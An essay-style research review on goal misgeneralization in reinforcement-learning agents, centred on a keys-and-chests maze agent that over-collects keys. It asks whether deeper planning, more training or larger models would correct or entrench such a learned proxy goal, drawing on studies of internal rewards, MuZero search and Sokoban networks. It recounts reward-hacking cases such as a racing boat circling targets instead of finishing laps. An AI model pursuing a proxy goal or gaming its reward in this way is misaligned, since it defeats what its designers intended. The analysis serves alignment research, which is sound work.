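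The damage is limited because an agent that maximizes chests plus w per key will never give up more chest reward than it gains in key reward. In the corridor at w = 0.5, the three keys add at most 1.22 to its objective, and the actual loss in chest reward is a quarter of that. Once the agent has the keys, the chest is the only reward left, so the only harm is a delay, which reduces the chest reward very little at a discount of 0.999.

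A deadline makes the harm larger. If the agent does not have time for everything, at w = 0.5 it would leave a chest shut to collect three more keys. Better planning would make it choose more efficiently, and a good planner might deliberately skip a chest that a worse one would have opened on its way. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, such an agent could miss a large share of the true reward.

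Keys that reappeared would remove the limit. Suppose the corridor has a single key, one step to the agent's left, that reappears each time the agent steps away. By moving back and forth, the agent can pick it up every second step, for an internal return of 4.74w. Opening the chest first and then returning to the key gives 0.656 + 2.04w. If w is above about 0.24, the agent prefers to keep collecting the key. It faces the same comparison every time it returns to its starting square, so it never opens the chest, even with unlimited foresight.

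Something like this happened in a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016 and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* discusses. The designers wanted the boat to finish its laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

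## Wrong goals that make up for weak planning

An agent might also have come to value keys for their own sake because it planned badly. If it couldn't plan as far ahead as the next chest, an internal reward for picking up keys would give it a nearer target, so it would open more chests in mazes where keys are scarce. The attraction to keys would have begun as a way to make up for weak planning, but it would still function as a goal. Whether better planning would help such an agent depends on whether the goal changes along with the planning.

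A second hypothetical corridor shows how this could happen. The agent has no key, the only key is 4 steps to its right, and the only chest is 4 steps beyond that. The world model is perfect, the discount is 0.9 and the planner counts only rewards within its simulation. If the agent aims only at the chest, it needs a lookahead depth of 8 to find any reward, and at smaller depths every move looks equally good. With any positive reward for picking up a key, a depth of 4 is enough, because the agent walks to the key first and is then only 4 steps from the chest.

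The table shows the true return in this corridor and in the earlier one, where the agent already holds a key and doesn't need the other three. An agent with nothing in range counts as earning zero.

| Planner | Corridor where it needs the key | Corridor with surplus keys |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 4, true reward only | 0 | 0.656 |
| Depth 4, plus 0.5 for each key picked up | 0.430 | 0 |
| Depth 8, true reward only | 0.430 | 0.656 |
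| Depth 8, plus 0.5 for each key picked up | 0.430 | 0.349 |

Where keys are scarce, the reward for keys makes up for four missing steps of lookahead. At depth 8 the agent no longer needs this reward, but its performance doesn't reveal that the reward is still present, because the reward does no harm there. It does harm only where there are surplus keys, and that harm depends on its size. A reward of 0.01 per key would help the shallow planner just as much in the corridor where it needs the key, and would do no harm at either depth in the corridor with surplus keys.

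### Rewards designed for weak planners

Designers sometimes add such rewards on purpose. Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) gives the example of a chess program rewarded for taking the opponent's queen as well as for winning. Wins are too rare to guide the program well, and capturing the queen is a useful subgoal, although the designer doesn't care about queens.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how much a planner can gain from a goal that differs from its designer's. They scored each agent by the designer's reward but let it plan with a separate internal reward. The agent moved in a three-by-three grid with walls between its rows, which made three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the far end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward was one point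 per worm eaten.

The agent could see the whole grid and planned with a world model learned from experience. Sorg and colleagues varied its lookahead depth from 0 to 9. From some positions it needed a depth of 8 to find the reward for eating the worm. A shallower planner that aimed only at worms would often find no reward within range and move at random.

The alternative internal reward had two parts, one for eating and one for trying actions the agent had not taken recently. The second part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so it was 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. An agent with this reward explores the corridors systematically until a worm comes within range.

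At each depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the mix of the two parts that led the agent to eat the most worms. They then compared the best mix with the designer's reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. At depth 0 the internal reward made no difference, because the agent did not plan. At intermediate depths it helped greatly, and sometimes the agent did at least as well as one with two more steps of lookahead and the designer's reward. From depth 8 the designer's reward produced the best possible behaviour, so no other reward could improve on it.

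The gain disappeared at depth 8 because the planner's only limitation was how far ahead it could look. In another experiment, the agent had practically unlimited lookahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, it got stuck searching places where it had once found food and ate barely one worm in 100,000 steps. With the best internal reward, it ate one about every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be ate one about every 9 steps. So a planner can need a substitute goal because its world model is poor, and looking further ahead will not remove that need.

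These rewards were for exploring, and the agent had nothing like keys to collect and hoard. An experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) is a closer match. The agent had to open one of two boxes and eat the food inside on the next step, before it escaped. Only eating counted towards the agent's score, but the best of the 54,000 internal reward functions tested also rewarded it for opening boxes. Some of the others led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time, but those agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box. However, the agent in this experiment had a different limitation. It learned by trial and error, without planning, and its life was too short for it to learn the best behaviour.

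These results show that a subgoal can be worth rewarding when an agent is limited, but not that ordinary training would create such a reward. In both studies, the researchers searched for the best internal reward themselves by running an agent with each candidate. PPO makes no such search. It could have produced something equivalent inside the keys agent's network, but Langosco and colleagues did not look for it.

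### If the planner improves and the goal does not

Sorg and colleagues chose a new internal reward at every planning depth, so their results describe an agent whose goals are adjusted as its planning improves. Such an agent stops needing a subgoal once it can plan far enough ahead, but the corridor where the agent needs the key suggests that it may still keep the subgoal. At depth 8 the planner earns 0.430 there with or without the reward for keys, so a search for the best reward would not favor either. The search would reject the reward for keys only in mazes where it made the agent earn less, for instance by sending it on a detour before a chest.

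If the internal reward instead stays fixed, a deeper planner gets better at pursuing the old subgoal, as it does in the corridor with surplus keys. Sorg and colleagues didn't test this case. To do so, they would have had to give a deep planner a reward they had chosen for a shallow one.

Sorg similarly varied the length of an agent's life. In his Fish-or-Bait game, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish, worth 1 point each. Fishing is harder to learn because the agent must carry each worm across the grid without eating it. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent had enough time to learn to fish but not to profit from it. The best internal reward for those lives encouraged the agent to eat worms and penalized it for eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured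 fish and penalized eating worms.

Sorg then compared an agent whose reward suited a life of 25,000 steps with one whose reward suited 26,000. The first soon settled beside the worms and kept eating them. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, then earned points faster and had overtaken the first by step 26,000. The worm-eater did not switch to fish when it had more time, because its internal reward steered it away from them.

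This supports the prediction for a fixed goal, with two reservations. Having more time to learn is different from planning further ahead. Also, an agent penalized for eating fish has a much stronger reason to avoid the designer's goal than an agent that merely likes keys as well as chests. An agent that mildly likes keys might still open the chest first if it could plan far enough ahead, as the agent with a reward of 0.2 per key did at depth 11.

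### The comparison with evolution

Barnett compared the pursuit of keys to the craving for calories, and Singh and colleagues give a reason why evolution might have produced that craving. They treat natural selection as the designer, reproductive success as the true reward, and whatever an animal finds rewarding from birth as its internal reward. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best to value only its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate steps such as eating.

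Langosco and colleagues apply the same idea to trained agents. They compare the substitute goals that these agents may learn with a human goal such as "eat rich food". They credit Singh and colleagues with observing that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more true reward when they train on a substitute for it.

The two readings correspond closely to psychologists' distinction between primary and secondary reinforcers. A primary reinforcer, such as food, is rewarding without any learning. A secondary reinforcer becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary one, and according to Singh and colleagues it loses its effect unless the two often occur together again. They compare secondary reinforcers to the value estimates of a reinforcement-learning agent. A key is a secondary reinforcer on the planning-error reading, but has become a primary one on the terminal-goal reading.

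The comparison makes the terminal-goal reading more plausible, since people can foresee the effects of overeating and still feel the craving. But it is weaker evidence about how the keys agent learned. Singh and colleagues describe two separate processes, in which evolution sets an animal's rewards over many generations and the animal then learns values during its own life. The keys agent went through only one process, in which the true reward was available throughout and never included keys.

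### Why behaviour at one depth fits both readings

A value estimate can have exactly the same effect on behaviour as an internal reward. Suppose two agents are in the corridor with surplus keys, and both get 1 point for opening the chest. At the end of its simulation, the estimating agent also adds a stale value estimate of 0.8 for each key it holds. The hoarding agent instead gets an internal reward of 0.8 after every step for each key it holds.

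At depth 1, the simulation has only one step, which is also its last, so the two agents agree on the score of each move. Each collects the three surplus keys, and then all its moves score equally. If the agents break ties in the same way, they behave identically from then on. If they wander next to the chest, both will open it, because the chest is worth 1 and the key it uses up is worth only 0.8.

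The two agents behave differently as soon as the planner looks two steps ahead. Suppose both agents stand next to the chest with four keys, no other keys are left to collect, and the agents are allowed to stand still.

| Agent and depth | Score for opening the chest now | Best score for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating agent, depth 1 | 3.060 | 2.880 | Opens the chest |
| Hoarding agent, depth 1 | 3.060 | 2.880 | Opens the chest |
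| Estimating agent, depth 2 | 2.844 | 2.754 | Opens the chest |
| Hoarding agent, depth 2 | 5.004 | 5.634 | Waits |

At depth 2, the hoarding agent's best plan is to wait one step and then open the chest. After waiting, it plans again and reaches the same conclusion, so it never opens the chest. At every greater depth, it plans to open the chest on the last step of its simulation, so it keeps postponing in the same way. Even with unlimited foresight, it would leave the chest shut, because keeping the key is worth 8 points to it in the long run and the chest is worth only 1.

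At its original starting position, the estimating agent again goes straight to the chest from depth 10. The hoarding agent collects all the keys and keeps them. An observer who had seen only the two depth-1 agents could not have predicted that better planning would correct one and make the other useless.

An observer faces the same problem with the keys agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. Its preference for keys could come from a stale estimate, a goal, or a learned habit that does not separate the two. Observing the agent in more mazes would not show how deeper planning would affect that preference.

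### Rewards that better planning would correct

The match between estimates and rewards is not limited to depth 1. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that every value estimate has an internal reward that ranks plans in the same way at every finite depth. If L(s) is the value estimate for a situation s, the matching reward adds a bonus to the true reward for each step from s to the next situation s′:

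bonus = γL(s′) − L(s).

When the planner adds up the discounted bonuses, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. After H steps the total is γ^H L(s_H) − L(s_0), where s_0 is the starting situation and s_H the last one in the simulation. The first term is the value estimate the planner would otherwise have added. The second is the same for every plan that starts from the same place, so it can't affect the choice. Sorg and colleagues caution that some approximate planners might still behave differently with bonuses than with a value estimate, although the ones they studied do not.

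With an estimate of 0.8 per key and a discount of 0.9, the bonus, valued at the start of each step, adds 0.72 when the agent picks up a key, subtracts 0.08 for every further step that the agent holds it, and subtracts 0.80 when the agent uses it. The discounted deductions eventually add up to exactly 0.72, whether the agent uses the key or holds it forever. Keys therefore bring no net bonus in the long run, but a shallow planner favors them because it counts the initial 0.72 and only some of the deductions.

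An agent with this internal reward goes for the keys first at planning depths up to 9. At depth 10 it scores the chest-first plan at 0.414 and the keys-first plan at 0.386, so it switches to the chest, as the estimating agent does. Better planning corrects its behaviour even though its internal reward includes keys.

Rewards of this form are called potential-based shaping rewards, and L is called the potential. Shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent in learning a hard task. Sorg describes an early case in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Without a penalty for travelling in the wrong direction, it rode in circles. A potential-based bonus avoids this because an agent that leaves a spot and returns gains no more than one that stayed there. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that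 adding a reward of this kind never changes which behaviour is best, and they identified the conditions an added reward must meet to guarantee this in general.

The hoarding agent's reward does not meet those conditions. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) distinguishes direct rewards, which are given for the current level of some quantity, from potential-based rewards, which are given for an improvement in it. The hoarding agent gets a direct reward for its stock of keys, so it can keep receiving reward without doing anything.

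No value estimate can reproduce such a reward at every depth. Sorg and colleagues proved this by comparing two routes with the same start and end. An estimate applied at the end of the simulation has to score both routes the same, but a reward can depend on what happens along the way. In the corridor, the agent could step onto the nearest surplus key and then wait, or wait and then step onto the key. Both plans end in the same place with the same two keys. The estimating agent scores both at 1.296. The hoarding agent scores the early pickup at 2.736 and the late one at 2.016, because it gets more reward for holding the key longer.

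This extra freedom can make internal rewards useful even to deep planners whose search is unreliable. Sorg and colleagues tested a planner in small mazes full of pits, where one move in five failed, and it sampled only two possible outcomes for each move it considered. Even when it used the exact optimal value at the end of each simulation, it did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because sampling errors accumulated with depth. Internal rewards chosen for the planner brought it close to the best possible behaviour at every depth tested. A planner like this one would need a more accurate search, not just a deeper one, before it could do without a substitute goal.

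Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, among agents that learn values by trial and error, one that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with its value estimates set according to the potential. For many ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave indistinguishably. An experimenter who found that an agent had an internal reward for keys would therefore need to know the reward's form before predicting the effect of better planning. A reward that the agent must later give back would lose its influence as the planner looked further ahead, but one that the agent could keep might not.

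## What happens when a trained agent is given more planning

Both readings assume that the keys agent has a goal and a way of working out how to reach it. But training may have given it only learned responses, such as stepping towards a nearby key, that scored well where keys were scarce. In that case, "the same agent with better planning" does not yet describe anything, because the network has no search to deepen and no ranking of outcomes to guide it. An experimenter would have to add both, and how they did so could determine what the new agent pursued.

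### A network with neither a planner nor a goal

Langosco and colleagues allow for this position, since they state that goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that has learned no optimization process of its own. Their formal test for goal-directedness doesn't rule it out either. The test estimates whether a path came from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device", meaning a policy that optimizes nothing. In their grid, a path to the square where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. But the test uses only the path, and a fixed rule that steps towards the nearest key from any square would also produce tidy, purposeful paths without comparing outcomes.

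The keys agent's skill in new mazes counts against the crudest version of this position, because the agent can't simply have memorized routes. Still, a general response can look a lot like planning. For example, a network could spread a signal outwards from every key through the open squares and step wherever the signal is strongest. That would find short routes to keys in any layout. One could reasonably call such a network either a planner with keys as its goal or a reflex that responds to distant keys.

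The parts of a trained agent can also be inconsistent with each other. In the CoinRun test where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor always ran through it. Although the two had trained together on the same rewards, Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

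A planner that sought the critic's highest estimate would stop at the wall, while one that relied on the actor to propose moves would mostly consider running through it. Neither would look for the coin, and it is hard to say which would be the original agent with better planning.

Langosco and colleagues point out another possible mismatch, in which an actor pursues the wrong thing even though its critic has learned the correct values. If the keys agent were like that, looking one step ahead with the critic could be enough to stop the detours. This would look like strong support for the planning-error reading, even though the critic had never overvalued keys and the fault lay in the actor's habits.

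An experimenter might try to avoid choosing between actor and critic by inferring a reward from the agent's behaviour and planning with that. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. Some differ only in scale, which is harmless, while others match in every situation the agent has met but differ elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization to the second kind of ambiguity. In key-scarce mazes, a reward for chests and a reward for both chests and keys could fit the agent's behaviour almost equally well.

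### Ways of adding planning

Several changes could count as better planning, and they leave different parts of the agent as training made them.

| Change | What stays as trained | What it would suggest if the detours for surplus keys stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search that ends in the agent's own value estimates | Value estimates and learned reward model | The estimates overrated keys, and the reward model did not overrate them by much |
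| A more accurate world model | Value estimates and learned reward model | The agent had mispredicted what its moves would lead to |
| Extra computation in a recurrent network | Every weight in the network | The network had been acting before it finished working out a plan |
| Search over the true reward | Nothing that has to affect the agent's aims | The new planner can solve the maze |

Searching over the true reward is the easiest of these to do, but it is the least informative because it replaces whatever the agent was pursuing with the designers' goal.

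Deeper search over the agent's own value estimates also needs a reward model, which the keys agent lacks. Searching without reward would give misleading results. Suppose a planner in the corridor with surplus keys looks only for the highest value estimate it can reach, and the estimate is 0.8 for each key held. Opening the chest uses up a key and lowers the estimate, so the planner takes all three surplus keys and leaves the chest shut, however far ahead it looks. Its only mistake is a stale estimate, but it behaves exactly like one whose final goal is to hold keys.

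Extra computation comes closest to letting the same agent think for longer. It requires a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and so can keep computing while the maze stays the same. The keys agent has no memory of earlier images, so if an experimenter made it wait, it would see the same screen and compute the same answer again.

No published study appears to have made any of these changes to an agent with a known misgeneralized goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, varied their agents' training but not their planning. Researchers who have varied planning mostly worked with agents that had learned the intended task. Their results show how much a trained agent can change when given extra planning, but they are only indirect evidence of what extra planning would do to a wrongly learned subgoal.

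### More search for an agent that already plans

Much of this evidence comes from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a world model and plans with it. The model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, but not what the screen will look like. MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a series of simulations that each add one imagined situation to a tree of possible futures. A learned policy, called the policy prior, steers the simulations towards moves it rates as likely. A learned value estimate scores the situation where each simulation ends.

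In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the maze game Minipacman. They compared versions of MuZero that used deep search for different purposes, scoring each from 0 for a random policy to 100 per cent for full MuZero.

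| What MuZero used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step planning in training) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and choosing moves in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during learning. Only the last increase, from 90.3 to 100 per cent, came from giving a trained agent more planning. In a separate comparison, trained agents that searched at test time scored 7.4 points higher than agents that followed the policy prior without searching.

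Still more search did not help much. The agents usually ran 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower, possibly because errors in the learned model built up over longer simulations. When Hamrick and colleagues let the agents plan with the real game simulator, extra search raised the median by only about 2 points.

Hamrick and colleagues then took Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. When the agents searched with the learned model, performance improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and dropped sharply after that. Searching with the simulator instead helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. By 3,125 simulations, performance had begun to fall even with the simulator.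 Hamrick and colleagues attribute this decline to errors in the value estimate and the policy prior.

This is evidence against relying on planning to correct a bad estimate in practice. It does not contradict the mathematical guarantee that deep enough lookahead will correct one, because the guarantee assumes a search that finds the best sequence of moves, and MuZero's search examines only a small part of the tree. The Minipacman test also had no equivalent of surplus keys. The layouts changed, but nothing that had been useful in training became useless. The test therefore measured how well planning restores an agent's competence, and it is only weak evidence about the agent's goal.

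Another of their experiments resembles the CoinRun mismatch. They replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and does not use the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, where the agent has five possible actions, five simulations let it try each action once and take the one with the best estimate. This did much worse than following the policy prior without search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimate is unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes, so a planner that considers all actions equally will often choose one whose estimate is far too high.

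These searches were also shallow. With five actions, 625 simulations cover every sequence of three actions and about three quarters of the sequences of four. In the corridor with surplus keys, the planner with a stale estimate turned towards the chest only when it looked at least ten steps ahead. A breadth-first search to that depth would take about 12 million simulations if it did not merge routes that lead to the same situation.

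Using the policy prior lets the search go deeper, but the prior can carry the old habit into the search. At each branching point, MuZero simulates the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.25 × P × √N/(1 + n),

where Q is the move's average simulated return so far on a scale from 0 to 1, P is its probability under the prior, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and n is the number that have tried this move. (The constant rises very slowly with N.) Suppose a keys agent has a prior of 0.95 for moving towards the keys and 0.05 for moving towards the chest. The key move has an average return of 0.5, and an untried move counts as 0. The search will not try the chest move until it has run about 98 simulations. In most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues used, MuZero would have stopped at 50 or fewer.

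MuZero adds some random noise to the prior at the start of the search, which would sometimes lead the search to consider the chest move sooner. Still, an agent could keep collecting keys after a substantial increase in search, even if it did not value them, because the prior it learned in training determines which futures the search examines.

### Later work on MuZero

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to the world model. The researchers trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three simple control and video games, then compared the returns the model predicted for various policies with their actual returns. The model was less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data, which limited how much planning could improve on the agent's existing behaviour. The policy prior reduced the effect of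 these errors by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model was more reliable.

A keys agent built like MuZero would have a related difficulty. Its training data would contain few full inventories, so its model would be least reliable for the very futures the agent needed to compare. MuZero's model also learns to predict reward and value, so an experimenter who retrained it for accuracy could not easily be sure of leaving the agent's goal unchanged.

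Planning can still help when the model is imperfect. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) confirms, in two board games and three Atari games, that MuZero's model grows less accurate the further ahead it simulates. It also finds that planning corrects for some of the inaccuracy, so MuZero still plays well. He and colleagues also found that, over the course of training, MuZero did substantially better with search than with its policy prior alone in the games they studied.

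Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), a group that included Hamrick, most directly revised the earlier finding on new mazes. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, they tested MuZero on unseen levels of all 16 Procgen games, the suite the keys-and-chests game comes from. They trained the agents on 500 levels of each game and scored them on a scale from the game's minimum score to its maximum. MuZero averaged 0.50, while a closely matched agent without a world model averaged 0.36. When that agent also learned a world model but did not plan with it, its score rose to 0.45.

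Planning seems to help in unfamiliar levels, though most of the difference came from what the network learned by having to predict the future. The remaining 0.05 includes the effects of both thinking ahead during the test and using a model in training, because Anand and colleagues count both as planning. Training the network to also predict its own future internal states raised MuZero's score to 0.64, a much larger gain than planning gave.

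Anand and colleagues drew their new levels from the same generator as the training levels. In the keys game, that would mean new mazes where chests still outnumber keys, so the old habit would still work. Their second set of tests came closer to a change of goal, because a simulated robot arm had to perform tasks with reward functions it had not trained on. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5 per cent of attempts at new ones, against 6.8 per cent for the agent without a model. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 17.7 and 10.8 per cent. On the tasks it had trained on, MuZero succeeded in 97.6 per cent of attempts in the ten-task case and 77.2 per cent in the 45-task case. They give several possible reasons for MuZero's lower success on new tasks, including that the model had seen data slanted towards the training tasks and that it may have represented the features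 important to those tasks at the expense of others.

The target a planner aims at can matter more than how hard it searches. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) varies the target and the amount of search in four control tasks while keeping a learned world model fixed. The planner proposes many action sequences and refines the best ones over several rounds. On every task, two rounds of search towards an intermediate target beat 30 rounds towards the final goal. This fits the earlier argument that a nearer target can make up for weak planning. The extra rounds made the search more thorough but did not make up for an unhelpful target, so an experimenter who gave a keys agent more rounds and saw no change would learn little about the effect of looking further ahead.

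### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

An agent can also learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, with no explicit world model, and runs three rounds of internal computation for every move.

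Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would later push a box off each square of the board, if at all. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few rounds of computation, it had switched to a longer route that worked.

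To check that the agent used these plans, they altered the network's activity directly. They built levels with a short and a long path, then changed the activity to mark the short path as one the agent would never take. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. When they altered the planned routes for pushing boxes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

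The agent was also made to stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Its plans became steadily better predictors of what it went on to do. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the same point as it began to form plans.

These results weaken the claim that networks trained in this way contain only reflexes. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a feedforward network, the same general type as the keys agent's. But they caution that nobody yet knows whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban severely penalizes thoughtless moves. In the keys game's training levels, heading for the nearest key was nearly always good enough, so the agent had less pressure to learn to plan.

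The closest evidence about subgoals comes from a similar network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave the network six thinking steps at the start of each level, and its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, thinking for longer kept it from pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early, a mistake that could make the rest of the puzzle impossible.

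The rewards in this game make it a useful comparison with the keys example. The agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. A hasty first push can earn the 1 point soon but may forfeit the 10. Given more computation with the same weights, the agent became less likely to rush for the smaller reward, as we would expect if the rushing was a planning error.

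However, the network had already learned from levels where a hasty push spoiled the result, so the extra time let it apply what it had learned. The keys agent never had the chance to learn that a surplus key is useless, so it might have no relevant knowledge to apply with more computation. Placing boxes on targets was also part of the true reward, and every box had to reach a target eventually, so the box-pushing agent was wrong only about when to place them.

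The effect of extra computation on a wrong subgoal may depend on how the network builds its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of a Sokoban network, explains part of the mechanism. The network stores future moves as activity at particular places on the board. It extends each route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity that travels back along a route and erases its last few steps, which lets another route form.

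If a keys network worked this way and treated keys as the ends of its routes, extra computation would give it longer and better routes to keys. This would match the terminal-goal reading, though the network might contain nothing that could be called a reward for keys. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the network they studied was comparing the values of different plans and found none, although they had low confidence in that result. The distinction between a stale value estimate and an internal reward is clear in a planner that adds up numbers, but it may have no obvious counterpart in a network that grows routes between places.

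The same study found that the Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time to plan. When the researchers forced it to think for six steps at the start, about three quarters of its early circles disappeared. A recurrent keys agent might also wander while planning and pick up keys in its path. If extra thinking time reduced the number of keys it picked up, part of the drop could come from less wandering rather than a change in how it valued keys.

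### Rejecting targets the agent cannot reach

Another way to improve planning is to stop the planner from aiming at things that can't happen. Some planners imagine future situations and use them as intermediate targets. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) built an add-on that estimates whether the agent can reach each proposed target. The add-on learns from the agent's behavior, and the agent's other parts can stay as they are, so this is one of the cleaner examples of improving a trained agent's planning without changing its goal.

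The add-on learns to estimate how many steps the agent would need to get from one situation to another. Whenever an episode ends before the agent reaches a target, the estimate for that target goes up, and for an impossible target it keeps rising towards infinity. An agent learns only from places it has been, so the add-on would learn little about impossible targets from ordinary experience. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train it on targets that the planner has imagined and on situations from other episodes.

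The researchers tested the add-on in a grid game where the agent must find a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster, while avoiding lava. The agent can't put down either item after picking it up. Some imagined targets are impossible from any starting point, such as a board with no agent on it. Others are possible in general but not from the agent's present position, such as not having the sword after picking it up. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the experiments in more detail and reports that about 3 per cent of one planner's proposed targets could never occur, and about 5 per cent were out of reach from where the agent stood. The agents trained on 50 layouts and then faced new ones, some with more lava. The add-on made the planners choose impossible targets less often and improved their performance.

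That is evidence that better planning can stop an agent from pursuing one kind of wrong target. But it would help the keys agent only with the unreachable icons in its inventory display, because the add-on doesn't change how the planner scores targets. The planner still adds the reward expected on the way to the discounted value estimate at the target. In the corridor with surplus keys, a stale estimate of 0.8 per key gives the farthest surplus key a score of 0.9^3 × 3.2, or 2.33. The chest scores 0.656, so it would still rank below that key even if the planner had perfect knowledge of what the agent can reach.

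The result could be different if the plan included the purpose of fetching the key. Suppose the plan was to fetch a second key and then open a second chest. The corridor has only one chest, so the add-on should reject the final target, and the planner would then have no reason to fetch the key. If the agent valued the key for its own sake, there would be no further target for the add-on to reject.

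## What further training and larger models do to a learned subgoal

Developers usually make an agent more capable by training it for longer or building a larger one, rather than by adding a planner to a finished network. Either change can alter the agent's goal as well as its foresight, because training adjusts the same weights for both. Longer training also tends to expose the agent to new situations. If an agent stopped collecting surplus keys after more training, it might have learned to foresee that they were useless, or it might have lost an attraction to them. The new situations could have caused either change.

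### Mazes in which the wrong goal costs reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify mazes, or levels, by whether training in them could discourage an unintended goal, which they call the proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true reward, so an agent loses no reward by pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than some amount C.

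In their version of keys and chests, the proxy goal rewards picking up keys as well as opening chests. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing, because this goal favours long detours. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are only approximately non-distinguishing, because an agent with the proxy goal would still open chests but would collect keys somewhat too early.

Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 shows that if α is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. Such a policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If every level after training is distinguishing, its average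 return can fall short of the best possible by more than C. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and ordinary training might still find a better one.

By the same reasoning, the possible benefit of longer training depends on how many training levels are key-rich. Suppose detours for surplus keys lower the agent's return by 0.05 in each key-rich level. If one training level in ten is key-rich, the habit lowers the average return by 0.005, so training rules it out only when the agent's average return is less than 0.005 below the best possible. If one level in a thousand is key-rich, that gap shrinks to 0.00005. If no levels are key-rich, the habit doesn't lower the training return at all, and even perfect training could leave it in place.

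Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with domain randomization, a standard training method that draws levels from a fixed mix. Each keys-and-chests agent trained for 400 million steps. The share of key-rich levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with further runs at zero and 100 per cent. Agents over-collected keys unless the share was around 10 per cent or more. At 1 per cent, an agent would have trained on roughly 31,000 key-rich levels and still over-collected keys.

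Langosco and colleagues had found a lower figure in CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became far less likely to run past it to the end of the level, and raising that share helped further. They didn't test any smaller share except zero, so the threshold could be lower still.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training largely avoided it |
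|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right-hand end | 2% or less |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner, where the cheese usually is | About 10% |
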